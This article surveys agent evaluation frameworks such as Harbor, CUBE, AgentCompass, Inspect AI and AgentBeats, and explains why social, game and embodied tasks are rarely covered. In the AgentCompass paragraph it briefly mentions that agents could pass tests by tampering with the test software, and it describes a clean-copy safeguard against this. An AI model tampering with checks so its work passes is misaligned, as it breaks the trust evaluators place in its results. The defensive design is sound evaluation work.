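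Harbor uses one container per task and puts the boundary between benchmark and agent in nearly the same place as CUBE. A task consists of an instruction, an environment image, settings and a program that checks the result. Harbor usually runs a complete agent, such as Claude Code, on the task instead of offering actions one by one. This would suit the bug-fixing team, which could keep its own schedule, messages and memory.

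By late 2026, researchers were using Harbor for training as well as testing. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) used it to collect training examples, train a model and evaluate it. The study ran the same model in several harnesses and excluded one from training to test how well the model performed in a harness it had not been trained on.

OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, also standardizes the environment, mainly for reinforcement learning. Its environments accept Gym-style calls over the internet, and agents can use MCP to call tools. If several tasks share a service, such as WebArena's websites, the user has to set it up separately.

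NVIDIA's NeMo Gym is also for training, but it separates the agent's harness, the environment and the connection to the model so that they can run on different machines. It can run thousands of attempts in parallel.

AgentCompass similarly separates the parts of a test. The benchmark prepares the task and scores the result, the harness runs the agent, and the environment provides the files and commands. *AgentCompass* describes two kinds of harness. One runs the interaction loop inside AgentCompass, and the other starts an outside agent framework as a separate program in the environment. The bug-fixing team would need the second kind to keep LangGraph's scheduling. AgentCompass can then apply the team's changes to a clean copy of the project before testing them, so the agents can't pass by tampering with the test software.

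Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides standard parts for the whole evaluation process. According to *READY or Not* (2026), they cover defining the task, connecting agents and tools, isolating execution, scoring and logging. This makes Inspect AI more convenient than MASEval for a developer starting from scratch, but an existing team has to adapt to more of its structure.

### Why social, game and embodied tasks are often missing

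In July 2026, AgentCompass included over 20 benchmarks in five categories: tool use, web research, science, coding and productivity. It had no category for social interaction, games or embodied agents. Some of the other catalogs have the same gap, but not all of them. The entries for CUBE, NeMo Gym, OpenEnv and AgentBeats mostly reflect their catalogs in spring 2026:

| Catalog | Main areas | Social, game or embodied tasks |
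|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Software, web, computer use | None among the main areas |
| AgentCompass | The five categories above | No category |
| NeMo Gym | Mathematics, coding, tool use, safety | None among the main areas |
| Harbor | Established benchmarks, many in coding | Some puzzles, such as KUMO's deduction games |
| MASEval | Customer service, teamwork, security | Bargaining and Werewolf, through MultiAgentBench |
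| OpenEnv | Coding, web, games, simulation | Games and simulations |
| AgentBeats | 17 areas, including coding and web | Negotiation, debate and hidden-role games |

The catalogs partly reflect the backgrounds of the people who built them. Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench, and Lacoste and colleagues came to CUBE partly through their work on web agents. Lacoste has published six benchmarks for CUBE on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, covering programming, the command line, web browsing, the Windows desktop and simple arithmetic.

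These tasks are also easier to standardize. A coding task needs a container, a shell and some tests, so the same adapter code can serve many benchmarks with small changes. The output is usually just one record of the run and one score.

The Werewolves game from SocialGym would be much harder to offer through CUBE. The game's six players don't all see the same information, but `cube/reset` returns a single first observation, and `tools/call` doesn't identify which player is acting. `cube/evaluate` also returns only one reward, although the werewolves and villagers have opposite goals.

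A benchmark author could work around this by giving each player a secret code to include in every tool call. MCP servers already identify runs this way, using ordinary arguments. But if every author used a different method, a team would again need custom code for each game. CUBE's registry has a "multi-agent" label and a field for several rewards, so its developers have at least anticipated such benchmarks.

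AgentBeats avoids the problem because a judge agent can run a game by any rules and contact each player separately. Even there, developers may prefer to test one agent at a time. The project *werewolf social deduction agentbeats* (2026) has one agent play against fixed characters to reduce random variation in scores. This makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't test whether a framework can run a whole side.

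Embodied tasks require a simulator or a real robot, camera images and control signals, so robotics researchers have developed their own common interfaces. Leet and colleagues' Inspect Robots applies Inspect AI's approach to robots. They also mention XPolicyLab, which lets developers use the same robot-control program with different benchmarks and robots. The catalogs for general agents may lack embodied tasks partly because these interfaces already cover them. Separate interfaces don't help a developer who wants to compare a LangGraph team's performance on kitchen tasks with its performance on customer-service tasks such as handling returns.

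### Would something simpler do?

Researchers could agree on a small set of benchmarks instead of making hundreds of them compatible. Studying a few tasks in depth may teach them more than running many superficially. But developers might tailor their agents to the set, and Lacoste and colleagues point out that such sets tend to become outdated without being replaced. They also want general agents to succeed at many kinds of tasks.

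The proposal is still sensible for a single developer choosing a framework, since a few well-chosen benchmarks may cover the intended use. It would work less well for the field as a whole. If researchers picked the benchmarks that are easiest to run, the set would probably have the same gaps as AgentCompass.

Another alternative is to convert between existing formats. Lacoste and colleagues object that people still have to write and maintain the converters, and that each one can introduce new faults. But a converter between two platforms can save a lot of work, because it gives access to a whole catalog at once. *READY or Not*, which proposes a way to decide how much human oversight an agent needs, uses Inspect AI and loads tasks from Harbor through such a converter. CUBE also depends on converters, since its developers plan to write connectors for NeMo Gym and OpenEnv.

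Converters are therefore enough for many single-agent tasks, but they can't supply information that the original format leaves out. If a benchmark records one conversation for the whole team, no converter can reliably recover which agent wrote each message.

A common interface may also remove what makes a benchmark distinctive. The AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard* applies the principle "lean and general beats convenient-for-one" to proposed changes, so a feature that only a few social games need, such as separate observations for each player, could have trouble getting accepted. But CUBE doesn't force every benchmark to use the same tools. WebArena, for example, can come with ordinary browser commands, which researchers can replace without changing the benchmark's code.

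AgentBeats standardizes less, which gives benchmark authors more freedom. Its results can have any structure, so one judge agent may report money spent and another only a winner. A developer could connect the same team of agents to both and still have no common measure of cost. A reasonable compromise would be a small required core, with optional standard fields for each agent's observations, actions and costs. Simple benchmarks could omit those fields, and multi-agent benchmarks could use them instead of defining their own.

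The most serious objection is that each new standard adds to the fragmentation it is supposed to end. Besides CUBE, AgentBeats, MASEval and AgentCompass, there is *UniACE* (2026), which describes every benchmark as a set of instructions, tools and environments and runs it in a fixed harness. As is common with new standards, platforms also have little reason to support CUBE until it has many benchmarks, and benchmark authors have little reason to adopt it until platforms support it.

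Lacoste and colleagues reply that the proposals can work together. For example, an AgentBeats judge agent could get its environment from CUBE and still communicate with the tested agents through A2A. This seems realistic because the two standards cover different parts of the process. Seven researchers, including Lacoste, also co-wrote both papers.

Competition may produce a common format for some tasks before any agreement does. Harbor grew from 46 adapters in March to more than 80 benchmarks in September, while CUBE had about ten in the spring. Harbor is becoming a common format for tasks that fit in one container. But its success doesn't yet extend to shared environments such as WebArena, and it gives developers of social games little reason to choose the same format for players with private information.
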